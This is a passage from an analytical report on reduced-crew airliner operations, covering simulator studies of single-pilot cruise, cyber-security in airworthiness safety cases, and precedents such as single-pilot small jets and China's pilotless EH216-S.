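In one scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires and grew worse. The lone pilot had no rule for when to call for help. Pilots who expected the workload to rise and ended the single-pilot segment early had an easier time than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through a standard decision method, setting out the facts, options and risks before deciding.

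This mistake is the study's clearest example of the value of a second opinion. It doesn't show how much more often lone pilots make such mistakes, because no crew flew the scenario with both pilots present from the start, and two pilots can also choose badly.

In the other scenario, two successive faults disabled two hydraulic systems. Niedermeier and Buch selected this failure because it produces a long list of actions. The lone pilot's workload could become high, though it varied widely between crews. Participants considered a working autopilot essential for completing the actions alone. They could have saved work and avoided possible errors if the aircraft had automatically sent the effects of the failure to the tablet that calculates its performance.

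Most participants found the 15-minute rule difficult to follow, particularly when the captain was the one sitting idle. Pilots in the A320 experiment had similar doubts about their 20-minute recovery period, and some suggested that talking to each other might help the sleeper recover faster. The pilots also found it hard to work as a crew again after an interrupted segment, because one of them had missed so much. Rutten and colleagues recommend that aircraft systems give the returning pilot a summary of what has changed, which would help the pilot catch up but would not reduce grogginess.

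Rutten and colleagues expect pilots to ignore a fixed recovery time after waking if there is an emergency. In their fire scenario, the lone pilot may send the newly woken colleague to fight the flames at once. Letting pilots decide when they are ready is not a safe alternative, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly and tend to overestimate what they can do. The first officer who declared himself unfit may have been less dangerous than one who wrongly felt fine.

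Pilots in one experiment slept and then worked through a familiar checklist, while those in the other made difficult decisions without sleeping first. Neither experiment tested pilots who had to deal with a hard-to-understand failure immediately after waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night.

### Why equivalence was not demonstrated

The two samples were too small to demonstrate equivalence, even if every crew had performed perfectly. Niedermeier and Buch state that their experiment was meant to identify hazards and could not show how likely those hazards were. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the scenarios, in which Rutten and colleagues looked for a replacement for each safeguard the second pilot provides. They found no adequate one for cross-checking or for a colleague's ability to notice incapacitation, and no settled procedure for sleep inertia.

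Rutten and colleagues could not judge, for instance, how well a display would support the briefing between the pilots, because manufacturers had withheld details of their planned systems. The simulators also lacked these systems. In *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan* (2023), Buch acknowledged that an A320 cockpit might not adequately represent an aircraft built for such flights, and proposed choosing failures that would require much the same work in both aircraft. Choosing failures this way makes the comparison fairer for those failures, but it cannot show what new equipment would add.

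The study did not show that the operation would be unsafe. It gives no accident rate for the new concept or for today's flights, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. A manufacturer with a better cockpit might still meet the standard. The operation could also have a safety benefit that the scenarios do not capture, because pilots who have slept in the cruise may be more alert for the landing. But Rutten and colleagues could not say whether the extra opportunities to sleep would reduce fatigue overall. In the A320 experiment, one first officer was clearly less tired than his captain after a full segment, while the other was just as tired.

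Some gaps, however, have causes other than missing information. A pilot needs to visit the toilet and takes time to wake up, whatever equipment the aircraft has. These problems require changes to the concept itself, such as shorter segments or a third pilot.

EASA accepted the conclusion, but only for "the current cockpit design" and "within the limits of the research". Gilbert's press article *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* made it sound broader by presenting it as a finding about single-pilot flight, although it concerned aircraft with two pilots on board. A separate project report covered aircraft that carry only one pilot.

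### Manufacturers, airlines and pilots

According to Rutten and colleagues, manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to fly alone during long periods of cruise, and that this could lead to single-pilot operations with additional systems, new procedures and training. The study contradicts the first claim more directly than the second, because it found today's cockpits insufficient and could not examine future ones.

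Pilots' organisations have been critical. The American union ALPA wants two pilots on the flight deck at all times, and *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes growing attention from unions and professional associations in Europe. The project became so sensitive that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their website and kept them away from public conferences. The researchers replaced a planned public closing event for at least 50 outsiders with a restricted online meeting of 28 participants. This caution may have avoided some arguments, but it also let fewer independent experts question the work while it was under way.

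The researchers consulted a group that included Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the airline association IATA and two pilots' federations, the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA. The FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) were also members, and both attended the last workshop in January 2025. Ferraiuolo lists who attended but not what they argued, and taking part did not commit anyone to the concept or the findings. The views of the FAA and ICAO will matter if Europe goes ahead, because long-haul flights cross other countries' airspace.

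Rutten and colleagues examined each of an airline's costs, from fuel and maintenance to airport charges, and found that flying with one pilot in cruise would leave most of them unchanged. Airlines and manufacturers would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. The researchers expect no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer, and they found no sign that regulators intend to.

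That finding assumes that the present limits on pilots' working hours stay in place. Long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that crew members can take turns to rest. The manufacturers' main reason for the concept is to provide the same rest with two pilots, and a flight that now needs three would then need only two. Two pilots could not legally work such a long day under the present limits, so the study assessed a version of the concept that saves almost nothing.

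The version that would save money would be harder to make safe, because its longer working day would depend on both pilots getting their planned sleep. If a fault or a sick passenger interrupted that sleep, the crew would still have to complete the flight, or divert if they could no longer finish it within their permitted hours. Fischer and colleagues call this a key challenge, and one of their crews raised it unprompted.

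### The smart cockpit

EASA has a rulemaking task, RMT.0739, to develop rules that would permit these flights. The study has changed the order of the work, and rulemaking will now concentrate on advanced cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, according to EASA's project page. The 2025 edition of its safety plan includes the same change. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, called this a change of heart. EASA maintains that it expected the result because it had already said that cockpits would have to change.

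EASA calls the longer-term goal a "Smart Cockpit". It would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. EASA would consider smaller crews only after this equipment had proved effective in normal two-pilot service. This sequence is sensible because the second pilot would still be there when the equipment failed.

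In two-pilot service, airlines would soon learn how often a monitor raised false alarms and how well it recognised drowsiness, which is common. They would need many decades to learn how reliably it recognised a stroke, because at the American rate of 0.45 complete incapacitations per million hours, a fleet flying three million hours a year would have only one or two such cases annually. Evidence for that function would therefore have to come mostly from simulations and medical research.

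In November 2025, EASA extended the strategic volume of its safety plan to the end of 2026, with limited changes, while it revises the entire plan. It expects to finish the new version towards the end of 2026 and apply it from 2027.

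## Bringing cyber-security into the safety argument

A smart cockpit of the kind EASA wants would take more information from outside the aircraft and leave more decisions to software. An attacker who tampered with the information or the software could invalidate a safety assessment even if every failure rate in it was correct. Manufacturers normally analyse attacks and failures separately, under different standards. In a reduced-crew aircraft, both analyses have to support the claim that the operation is as safe as one with two pilots.

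According to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems used to control and monitor an aircraft. But attackers have more opportunities as avionics become more connected to other systems.

### Why attacks don't behave like failures

Safety engineers rely on redundancy because independent units rarely fail together. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if they run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to disable both. The chance of losing both is then the chance that the attack succeeds, and a third identical computer would not reduce it. Different software in each computer would help, unless both receive updates from the same maintenance laptop, which an attacker could use to reach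 them both.

Attackers can also choose when to attack. On a ten-hour flight with one 150-minute single-pilot segment, about a quarter of random failures would occur during that segment, whereas an attacker could target it every time. Engineers therefore cannot dismiss an attack on the grounds that the critical period is short, as they might a random failure.

Experience is a poor guide to future attacks. If an aircraft type has flown 30 million hours without a particular failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure occurs less than about once in ten million hours, provided the rate is constant. They cannot draw the same conclusion about an attack, because discovering one software flaw can expose every aircraft of that type on the same day.

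Reported cyber incidents across aviation vary widely from year to year. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* gives US totals of 290 in 2020, 562 in 2022, 151 in 2024 and 352 in 2025. These figures cover the wider industry and are not counts of successful intrusions into flight systems. Changes in reporting may explain some of the variation, but the 2024 total would still have been a poor forecast for 2025.

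### What a smaller crew changes

With one pilot at the controls, fewer people look at the data. As Rutten and colleagues point out, only an alert pilot may notice a false satellite position, and several of the lone captains in the A320 experiment were struggling to stay awake.

Many of the measures proposed to support a lone pilot also add connections that an attacker might exploit. For example, Rutten and colleagues suggest that single-pilot cruise might require a digital text link with controllers, which reduces misunderstandings and could help the returning pilot catch up. The FAA's proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) lists satellite communications, pilots' tablets, maintenance laptops, software loaded on the ground and GPS data among possible sources of vulnerability. The table gives examples of what could go wrong.

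| Support for the lone pilot | What it depends on | Possible effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages from controllers | The message link and ground network | The pilot follows a false instruction that nobody else has read |
| Failure data sent automatically to the pilot's tablet | A connection between the aircraft and a portable device | The tablet calculates the wrong landing distance |
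| System that detects incapacitation | Its sensors and software | The alarm stays silent, or goes off when the pilot is well |
| Automatic diversion and landing | Position and airport data, and authority over the controls | The system takes control from a healthy pilot |
| Remote operator | The data link and ground station | Help does not arrive, or commands come from an intruder |

An attacker could disable the incapacitation detector long before it was needed, without knowing when a pilot would fall ill. On the figures given earlier, detection and takeover may fail only about once in 450 cases. If altered software disabled the detector across a whole fleet, they would fail in every case in that fleet.

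### The link to a remote operator

For single-pilot aircraft supported from the ground, Rutten and colleagues identify two main unresolved issues: the security and reliability of the data link, and the performance of the ground pilot. The link may drop out, carry altered data, or deliver commands from someone other than the authorised operator. Protection against false commands can make a loss of contact more likely, because an aircraft that rejects every message it cannot authenticate will also reject the authorised operator's messages if a fault in the authentication equipment prevents it from verifying them.

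An average reliability figure can also mislead. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for an average of 36 seconds in a ten-hour flight. Random outages that short would rarely coincide with a pilot's collapse. But the average is no assurance against a deliberate outage during a hijacking, when the ground operator might be the only person able to help.

The protection the link needs depends on the operator's authority. If the operator can only advise, the pilot can reject a suspicious message, much as pilots can question a strange radio call today. If the operator can command the aircraft after the pilot collapses, nobody on board can overrule a false command, so misuse of the link could be catastrophic.

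Designers could reduce this risk by accepting remote commands only after a system on board has detected incapacitation. They could also limit the commands to choosing an airport, and have the aircraft check the terrain and runway length. An attacker would then have to defeat the detection system as well as the link, though one intrusion might be enough if both used the same network. The ground station needs as much protection as the link, because an intruder there could send false commands over a secure link. The aircraft also needs a safe plan for losing contact, whatever the cause.

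### The airworthiness security process

The FAA's proposed rule addresses "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", meaning deliberate interference with an aircraft's information or system interfaces. The definition includes malware but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. The rule would require protection only where interference could affect safety, so it would not cover the theft of passengers' credit-card details, which falls under other rules.

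Manufacturers use the standard DO-326A, or its European equivalent ED-202A, to build security into a design, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cybersecurity challenges grow across connected aircraft and satellite networks* explains. DO-356A and ED-203A provide methods for carrying out the process, and DO-355A and ED-204A cover aircraft in service. In outline, the manufacturer:

1. defines what needs protection, including the systems, their connections, and the people and organisations with access to them;
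2. identifies threat conditions, which are the effects an attack could have on the aircraft, and grades their severity;
3. works out how an attacker could cause each threat condition, and how likely the attempt is to succeed against the existing protection;
4. adds protection where the risk is too high, often in several layers;
5. tests the protection, partly by trying to break through it;
6. writes instructions for keeping the protection effective in service.

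Threat conditions resemble the failure conditions in a functional hazard assessment, so engineers can start from the same list of functions. They also have to reassess severity when the crew has one fewer pilot. A false message that two pilots would probably question may be much more dangerous if a tired pilot reads it alone.

Estimating an attacker's chance of success is the least certain part of the process. Analysts can consider how much knowledge, equipment and access an attack would take, and assign it a level such as "low" or "high". These levels help them decide where to add protection, but they are not measured probabilities. If an engineer assigned 10⁻⁵ to "low" and used that number in a fault tree, the result would look precise but have no basis.

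According to GAO, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture and the applicant's risk assessment, and the applicant must reduce any risks to the FAA's satisfaction. The FAA also approves the test plans and reviews the results of tests on a prototype aircraft with all its systems in place.

If testers fail to break into a system, that is only limited evidence that it is safe, because attackers may have more time or better information. The evidence is stronger if the testers are independent and have the design documents. It is stronger still if the architecture limits the damage from a successful intrusion, for instance by having no physical connection between the passenger network and the flight controls.

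Some of the protection depends on the airline. An airline must have a network security programme if the aircraft's certification relies on action by the airline. The programme covers access to networks and software, new threats, and how staff recognise an attack and recover from it. A safety argument that was sound at certification could therefore fail years later if the airline manages its maintenance laptops badly.

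### The rules in late 2026

In Europe, EASA added a specific requirement for aircraft security to its design specifications for large aeroplanes, small aeroplanes and rotorcraft in July 2020. The United States still relies on special conditions, which the FAA first used for this purpose in 2009 with the Boeing 787. These conditions generally require the applicant to prevent unauthorised access, prevent harmful changes to systems needed for safe operation, and establish procedures to maintain the protection.

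The FAA proposed a permanent rule for large aircraft, engines and propellers in August 2024. It had not sent a final version for White House review by 1 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). That day, the FAA published another special condition, for a Honeywell modification that may increase the Boeing 757-200's connections to outside networks. GAO still described the rule as a proposal in July, and the FAA does not appear to have issued a final version by early October.

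The delay makes little difference to new airliners, because the rule would largely turn existing special conditions into standard requirements. The lack of an equivalent rule for small aeroplanes and rotorcraft could matter more. The FAA proposed none because it considers its general rules for them sufficient, but several projects to fly without a pilot on board use small aircraft, which would rely heavily on software and data links. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* describes a separate FAA proposal that drone manufacturers protect equipment, systems and networks from unauthorised interaction.

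Responsibility for ground equipment is less clear. In 2023, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued cyber-security requirements for airlines and airports, which confused companies that expected such rules to come from the FAA. The two agencies later clarified that the TSA's requirements exclude anything inside or outside an aircraft that contributes to its airworthiness. This exclusion would seem to cover a remote co-pilot's ground station, but it might not cover the airline's office network, even if the two were connected.

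Europe's Part-IS rules, now fully in force, require organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect aviation safety. In *EASA's New Cyber and Data Risk Rule for Operators in Europe* (2026), Mumford stresses that Part-IS governs management systems and does not require new avionics.

Part-IS has applied since 16 October 2025 to airport operators and to companies that design or build aircraft, except those that work only on light types that EASA exempts. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Part-IS is now fully applicable*, reports that it took effect on 22 February 2026 for airlines, maintenance and training organisations, air traffic services and aeromedical centres. The supervising authorities' duties began the same day. EASA's *FAQ n.139292* acknowledges that some authorities might not have been fully ready when the first group had to comply.

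Compliance with Part-IS is still weak evidence that an organisation could stop an attack. EASA expected management systems to be at least "present" and "suitable" by February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*. The later stages are "operational" and "effective". An airline could meet this first expectation with a well-designed system that had not yet been shown to work in practice.

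### A false position during single-pilot cruise

Attacks on satellite navigation can undermine a safety argument from outside the aircraft. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver usually loses its position. Spoofing supplies false signals, which may produce a wrong position without warning. A reduced-crew safety argument has to deal with both, even though the FAA's definition excludes jamming. The security process arguably covers spoofing, because the FAA's list of vulnerable sources includes GPS data.

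Suppose one pilot is asleep and the other is monitoring the autopilot over a remote area. Both satellite receivers accept the same false signals, so the autopilot's corrections to keep the aircraft on its planned route steer it off that route, while the display shows nothing wrong.

| Safety claim | Why it fails | Evidence that could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Two receivers protect against a wrong position | Both use the same false signals | Laboratory tests of a comparison with a source that does not use satellites |
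| The aircraft warns of bad position data | Both receivers appear to be working normally | Measured detection times and false-alarm rates |
| The pilot notices a departure from the route | The display shows the aircraft on its route | Trials in which tired lone pilots face an unannounced false position |
| The resting pilot can help | That pilot needs time to recover and sees the same display | Trials showing that the lone pilot can deal with the problem unaided |
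| Terrain warnings and position reports still work | They may rely on the same false position | An analysis that traces every system using satellite data |

TCAS II may still protect against collision if satellite positioning is compromised, because it measures the distance to other aircraft by radio and compares altitudes based on air pressure.

An inertial navigation unit is the most useful independent source over the ocean. It calculates position from the aircraft's accelerations and rotations, so false radio signals cannot affect it directly. But many aircraft blend satellite data into the inertial position to correct its drift, and the blended position is no longer independent. The manufacturer would have to show that at least one inertial position remains unblended.

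Radio beacons on the ground can also reveal the error, though not in mid-ocean. A controller with radar can see the aircraft's actual position, but one who relies on position reports broadcast by the aircraft may see the same false position as the pilot.

Air traffic systems have security weaknesses of their own. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was not monitoring 62 of 85 air traffic systems for cyber threats in near real time. The FAA was still working on 35 of them in 2026, according to GAO.

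If other crews reported interference over the radio, a lone pilot who used only text messages would miss the warning unless someone passed it on. Rutten and colleagues do cite research suggesting that overheard conversations add little to pilots' awareness in cruise.

An automatic comparison between satellite and inertial positions has to allow for inertial drift. If an inertial unit can drift by two nautical miles an hour, the two positions could differ by eight nautical miles after four hours without any attack. An aircraft flying at 480 knots and heading 10 degrees off course moves about 1.4 nautical miles away from its route every minute, so an alarm set at eight nautical miles would sound after nearly six minutes. If the lone pilot then waited 15 minutes for a colleague to wake fully, the aircraft would move another 21 nautical miles off its route. A second alarm for sudden disagreement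 would often sound sooner, because the inertial unit drifts only about 60 metres in a minute.

A full crew might not notice the error either. In 1983, the three-person cockpit crew of Korean Air Lines flight 007 flew steadily farther off course for about five hours until a Soviet fighter shot the aircraft down, killing all 269 people on board. Nobody had attacked its navigation system. An automatic comparison could do better than today's crews, provided it doesn't rely on the false signals itself.

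GPS interference has become more common, but the available figures do not give a usable failure rate. In June 2025, EASA and the airline association IATA reported that losses of GPS signal had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. This is a relative increase, not a rate per flight hour, and it does not show how often receivers accepted a false position. A worldwide average rate would also be misleading for a flight near a conflict zone.

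It is safer to assume that false signals will reach the aircraft and show that the aircraft and pilot can deal with them. If false signals arrived once in 1,000 hours and every missed case led to a catastrophe, detection and recovery could fail no more than once in a million cases. Most missed cases in cruise would probably be less serious, but an aircraft that strayed into closed airspace could be in great danger. Airlines could reduce how often a lone pilot faces false signals by keeping both pilots at the controls near known interference. They would still need protection elsewhere, because interference can appear without notice.

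Some improvements are beyond the control of any manufacturer or airline. Rutten and colleagues report that more resilient navigation may require infrastructure changes and decisions by governments or international bodies.

### Joining the two analyses

Engineers can look for failures and attacks in the same hazard analysis. William Young and Nancy Leveson extended STPA into STPA-Sec for this purpose. Analysts keep the same losses, hazards and control structure, but when they ask why a controller might receive false information, they also consider deliberate causes. In the navigation example, safety and security specialists would both examine the autopilot's turn away from the route.

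This approach works best early in a design, when engineers can still remove a risky connection instead of guarding it. It does not show whether a receiver's software contains an exploitable flaw or how difficult an attack would be, so an applicant would still need the airworthiness security process.

A manufacturer could put all the safety and security evidence into one case. A reviewer would then see that the claim about redundant receivers depends on their resistance to false signals. But security evidence can go out of date overnight, and each newly discovered flaw could require changes throughout the document. Some of the evidence also has to stay secret. Rutten and colleagues found that manufacturers are developing defences against jamming and spoofing but have not published details, which makes independent review harder.

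Linked cases are separate documents, but each lists the claims it relies on from the other. The safety case might assume that the aircraft detects a false position within one minute, and the security case would then have to show that it does so when someone sends false signals deliberately. This fits present practice, because manufacturers already prepare the two kinds of evidence separately. The risk is that neither team addresses a problem. The security team might leave out jamming because it falls outside the official definition, while the safety team assumes that the security team has covered it.

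For a reduced-crew aircraft, it seems most practical to combine a shared hazard analysis with linked safety and security cases. Specialists would start from the same list of hazards and would not have to rewrite the whole safety case after every software update. Someone would still have to be responsible for each link and check it whenever either case changed.

### Fast patches and slow certification

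Security specialists want to fix a known flaw before anyone exploits it, while safety engineers need to check what else the fix might affect. For software at the highest assurance level, these checks can take far longer than writing the fix. Retraining a learned function may also change its outputs in situations unrelated to the flaw.

A fix to some Bombardier aircraft shows how long the official process can take. According to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), Canada's authority issued a directive in January 2025. The FAA's final rule, which requires locks on network interfaces to prevent unauthorised access, followed 13 months later. The FAA had sent owners and operators an earlier directive, so they could act before the final rule.

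Replacing equipment across a fleet takes even longer. AVweb's *FAA Sets Radio Altimeter Upgrade Deadlines* reports that US airlines have until the end of 2030 to fit radio altimeters that tolerate interference from new wireless services, and most other affected aircraft have until October 2034. The interference is unintentional, but it matters here because radio altimeters supply data to automatic landing systems, which a single-pilot aircraft might need if its pilot collapsed.

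Designers can speed up some fixes by keeping security software, such as the filters between networks, separate from flight functions. They could then update a filter without repeating all the autopilot tests. They would still have to show that the new filter does not block or delay messages the autopilot needs.

Security measures can also keep out people who should have access. Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001, and in 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain. An automated system that ignores commands from a suspected intruder could shut out a healthy pilot or a legitimate remote operator. The safety analysis has to include the security system's errors, just as it includes false alarms from an incapacitation detector.

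Until a security flaw is fixed, an airline that uses extended minimum-crew operations could suspend single-pilot cruise and keep both pilots at the controls. An aircraft with only one pilot on board, or none, would have to be grounded or keep flying with the flaw.

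## Aircraft approved, or seeking approval, with one pilot or none

Regulators have approved many small aircraft for a single pilot, and China has certified a passenger aircraft that has no pilot on board. Manufacturers can cite both as precedents for smaller crews. How widely each precedent applies depends on what the regulator approved, the kind of flying it allowed, and the evidence it relied on.

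### Small jets with one pilot

European rules class an aeroplane as complex if its maximum take-off mass exceeds 5,700 kg, it has more than nineteen passenger seats, it needs at least two pilots, or it has a jet engine or more than one turboprop. Rutten and colleagues list over 40 complex models and variants that EASA has approved for one pilot, including the Citation 525, the PC-24 and the HA-420 HondaJet. They conclude that single-pilot flying is established for complex aeroplanes below 5,700 kg, but the PC-24 weighs more than eight tonnes at take-off, so the precedent extends to heavier aircraft.

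The type certificates of these three jets allow either a pilot and a co-pilot, or one pilot in the left seat with extra equipment listed in the flight manual. On the HondaJet, that equipment is an autopilot and two quick-reference handbooks, one for normal procedures and one for emergencies. If the autopilot is not working, the HondaJet needs a second pilot.

The equipment list is short. The autopilot can hold the aircraft steady while the pilot reads a checklist, but none of the equipment will flag a bad decision or detect that the pilot has passed out. Some small jets now offer automatic landing, but regulators approved many of them for one pilot long before that feature was available.

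The approval also depends on the cockpit's equipment. EASA evaluated the workload with a particular arrangement of displays, autopilot and other avionics, so an owner can't change that arrangement significantly without the authority's consent, except where the approved equipment list allows it. The crew-size rule in CS-23 uses much the same criteria as 25.1523 and sets no numerical limit on workload, so the result is largely a judgement about one cockpit, and a manufacturer can't apply it to another.

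Operating rules add conditions for commercial flights with one pilot. The pilot must show proficiency in departures, approaches, engine management, emergencies and single-pilot CRM, and needs a minimum level of experience to fly at night or on instruments. For instrument flight, the autopilot must at least hold altitude and heading. The pilot may also face stricter visibility limits and a cap on how many aircraft types they can fly alone.

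### Why the approval does not transfer to airliners

Regulators accept more risk from small aeroplanes than from airliners. Under long-standing American guidance, a catastrophic failure condition on a typical light jet may occur up to once in 100 million flight hours, ten times the rate allowed for airliners. An applicant who had shown that one pilot was safe enough by the light-jet standard would still have to meet the stricter limit for an airliner. The heaviest small aeroplanes, such as the PC-24, already face the airliner limit of once in a billion hours. The stronger objection to using them as a precedent is that airliners carry more passengers, so the same accident rate would kill far more people.

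The service record is also of limited use. European companies need two pilots to fly these jets commercially, so Europe's single-pilot experience with them comes mainly from private flights. Rutten and colleagues don't compare accident rates for the same model flown by one pilot and by two. That comparison would be the most direct evidence available, but it would need careful interpretation, because an owner who flies alone at weekends may differ from a professional crew in many ways besides the number of pilots.

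A single-pilot airliner would have to fly and land itself if its pilot collapsed. In that respect, a pilotless aircraft is a closer precedent for it than a HondaJet is.

### China's special conditions for the EH216-S

The EH216-S is a small electric aircraft built by EHang, a company in Guangzhou. It takes off vertically and has 16 motors and two passenger seats. No airworthiness code covered a passenger aircraft without a pilot, so the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) wrote special conditions, which are requirements for a design that existing rules don't fit. China presented an English version to other governments in ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022).

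The general safety clause forbids a single failure from causing a catastrophe and describes probabilities in the same terms as the rules for airliners, from "remote" to "extremely improbable". But it doesn't assign numbers to these terms, and regulators have interpreted them less strictly for small aircraft than for airliners. How demanding the clause was in practice depends on the methods of compliance that EHang proposed and the CAAC approved.

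Several other clauses deal with the missing pilot:

- the flight-control system must work without the data link, and losing the link must trigger a contingency procedure;
- after a propulsion failure, the remaining motors must keep working without immediate action by the remote crew;
- the aircraft must keep itself within its safe limits in every phase of flight;
- it must detect and avoid terrain, obstacles, unsuitable weather and other unmanned aircraft;
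- no failure, on board or in the systems that support the flight, may take it outside its intended operation.

The clause on propulsion removes the assumption, common in conventional safety assessments, that a person will step in. This is necessary because if the aircraft lost all lift at its maximum height of 120 metres, it would reach the ground in about five seconds, too soon for an operator to notice the problem, understand it and respond.

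The clause on avoidance is weaker because its English text lists only unmanned aircraft. This may be a translation error, or the CAAC may have relied on keeping piloted aircraft out of the area. If it did rely on that, the requirement would have to change before the EH216-S could share airspace with helicopters.

Passengers also take on some of the crew's work. The remote crew must be able to give them safety instructions by sound, images or signs. The cabin must have a fire extinguisher that passengers can reach and use, because nobody else on board could put out a fire.

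The type certificate covers the aircraft, the ground control station and the 4G mobile data link, so the CAAC had to assess all three as one system. The *Type Certificate Data Sheet*, which the CAAC issued on 12 October 2023, requires the ground computers and their back-up power supply to be at least half charged before take-off.

### Limits on where and over whom it may fly

The 2023 data sheet for the CAAC's certificate restricts the EH216-S to daylight, to airspace closed to other traffic and to sparsely populated areas. The aircraft must stay in sight of the remote crew and may not fly over water, or in rain, snow, fog, thunderstorms or icing. The remote crew must include at least two operators, which equals the number of passenger seats, so the certificate provides no evidence that one person can supervise several such aircraft.

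Some of these limits still applied in 2026. Webull's *EHang publishes 2025 annual report on Form 20-F* (2026) summarises EHang's May filing, which describes flights as limited to daytime, segregated and uncontrolled airspace, and sparsely populated areas. EHang reported that an EH216-series aircraft crossed the Qiongzhou Strait in a demonstration flight in December 2025. The original data sheet would not have allowed this, so the crossing must have relied on a later amendment, a separate permission or a different variant.

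Limiting the population density of the areas an aircraft may fly over is an effective way to protect people on the ground. Suppose an aircraft crashes once in 10,000 flight hours and kills anyone within an area of 100 square metres. Over countryside with 10 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.001 people on average, so the aircraft would cause one death on the ground in 10 million hours. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would cause one in 20,000 hours. Keeping the aircraft out of the city reduces the risk by a factor of 500 without any improvement to the aircraft.

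The limit does not reduce the risk to passengers, who face one crash in 10,000 hours in either place. Flying only in daylight, good weather and empty airspace does make them safer, but a dependable aircraft protects them more. The case for approval under risk-based limits is therefore much stronger for a parcel drone than for an air taxi.

For this reason, Europe treats drones that carry people differently from those that don't. It grades many drone operations on a six-level scale, according to the danger to people below and to other aircraft, and requires more assurance at higher levels. EASA's *Special Condition for Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) contains design requirements for medium-risk operations, at levels III and IV. EASA followed it with *Special Condition for Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems – High Risk* (2021). Any drone flight that carries people falls into a separate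 category, for which the aircraft must be certified, even if it flies over empty countryside.

### Four certificates and no public ticket sales

Selling tickets to the public for flights on EHang's aircraft still requires a final approval, although EHang often says that it has all the certificates it needs. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) lists these as a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, a standard airworthiness certificate for the individual aircraft and an operating certificate for the companies that fly it. The CAAC issued the last of these in March 2025.

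EHang planned to start ticketed flights in March 2026, according to Quartr's *EHang (EH) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). In mid-July, its centre in Hefei was still running trials and had no permission to sell tickets. After a piloted light sport aircraft crashed in China in late June, regulators became more cautious about all low-altitude flying. The Chinese news outlet Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) describes slower approvals, deliveries and commercial launches across the industry. In August, EHang withdrew its forecast of 600 million yuan in revenue for the year. In November, *EHang Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, still described paid passenger service as advancing more slowly than hoped.

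EHang's founder said that the June accident had no direct connection with the company's aircraft. If so, the delay is not a finding against the EH216-S, but it shows that an operation with every technical certificate can still depend on how much risk the authorities will accept at the time.

EHang's safety record is encouraging but short. The company reports nearly 100,000 safe flights in 23 countries, and 17 months of routine trials at Guangzhou and Hefei (Unmanned Airspace, *EHang Q2 2026 results*, 2026). The flight total covers the whole EH216 series, and EHang doesn't define "safe". Even if none of 100,000 flights ended in a fatal accident, the true fatal accident rate could be as high as about one in 33,000 flights, at 95% confidence.

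If the flights lasted ten minutes on average, that would be one fatal accident in about 5,600 hours. The medical rule for airline pilots starts from a target of one in 10 million hours. To show through flight experience alone that it meets that target, EHang would need about 180 million ten-minute flights without a fatal accident. Those flights would also need to take place in the conditions of the proposed service, because flights over a park in good weather are weak evidence of safety over a city at night.

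### Accepted plans and granted certificates

Companies often announce that a regulator has accepted their certification plan. In the plan, the company lists the rules that apply and explains how it will show compliance with each one, for instance by analysis, laboratory tests or test flights. By accepting the plan, the regulator agrees that such evidence would be suitable, but the company still has to produce it and might fail.

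According to EHang's *Airworthiness Certification Process*, the parties signed the certification plan for the EH216-S about a year before the aircraft received its type certificate. In between, the CAAC checked that a prototype matched the design, and test flights continued until August 2023. AAM International's *EHang Obtains Type Certificate for EH216-S* (2023) reports that the programme also included extensive laboratory and ground tests.

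Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, announced in 2023 that the FAA had accepted its plan for automating the Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engined turboprop widely used for cargo. The Caravan already has a type certificate, and the company says its plan relies on existing rules without special conditions or exemptions. This avoids a long negotiation over new requirements. The plan also excludes passengers, so a failure would mainly endanger people on the ground and in other aircraft.

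Wisk, a subsidiary of Boeing, has a harder task in seeking approval for its four-seat electric air taxi, a new design with no pilot on board. A supervisor on the ground would oversee the flight. The FAA has to settle the airworthiness requirements for such a design before Wisk can show that the aircraft meets them. According to Neogi and colleagues, electric air taxis are intended to fly low over densely populated cities, closer to other aircraft than usual. The limits that made the EH216-S easier to approve would rule out most of these flights.

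Neither American company had announced a certificate for flights without a pilot on board by the end of 2025.

| Aircraft | People in control | Route to approval | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation 525, PC-24, HA-420 | One pilot on board | Full type certification as small aeroplanes | Certified, but European commercial flights need two pilots |
| EHang EH216-S | At least two remote operators | Special conditions and strict operating limits | Certified in 2023, with public ticket sales still awaiting approval in August 2026 |
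| Reliable Robotics' Cessna Caravan | Remote pilot, as the eventual aim | Modification of a certified aircraft under existing rules | Plan accepted in 2023, no certificate by the end of 2025 |
| Wisk air taxi | Supervisor on the ground | Type certification of a new design | No certificate by the end of 2025 |

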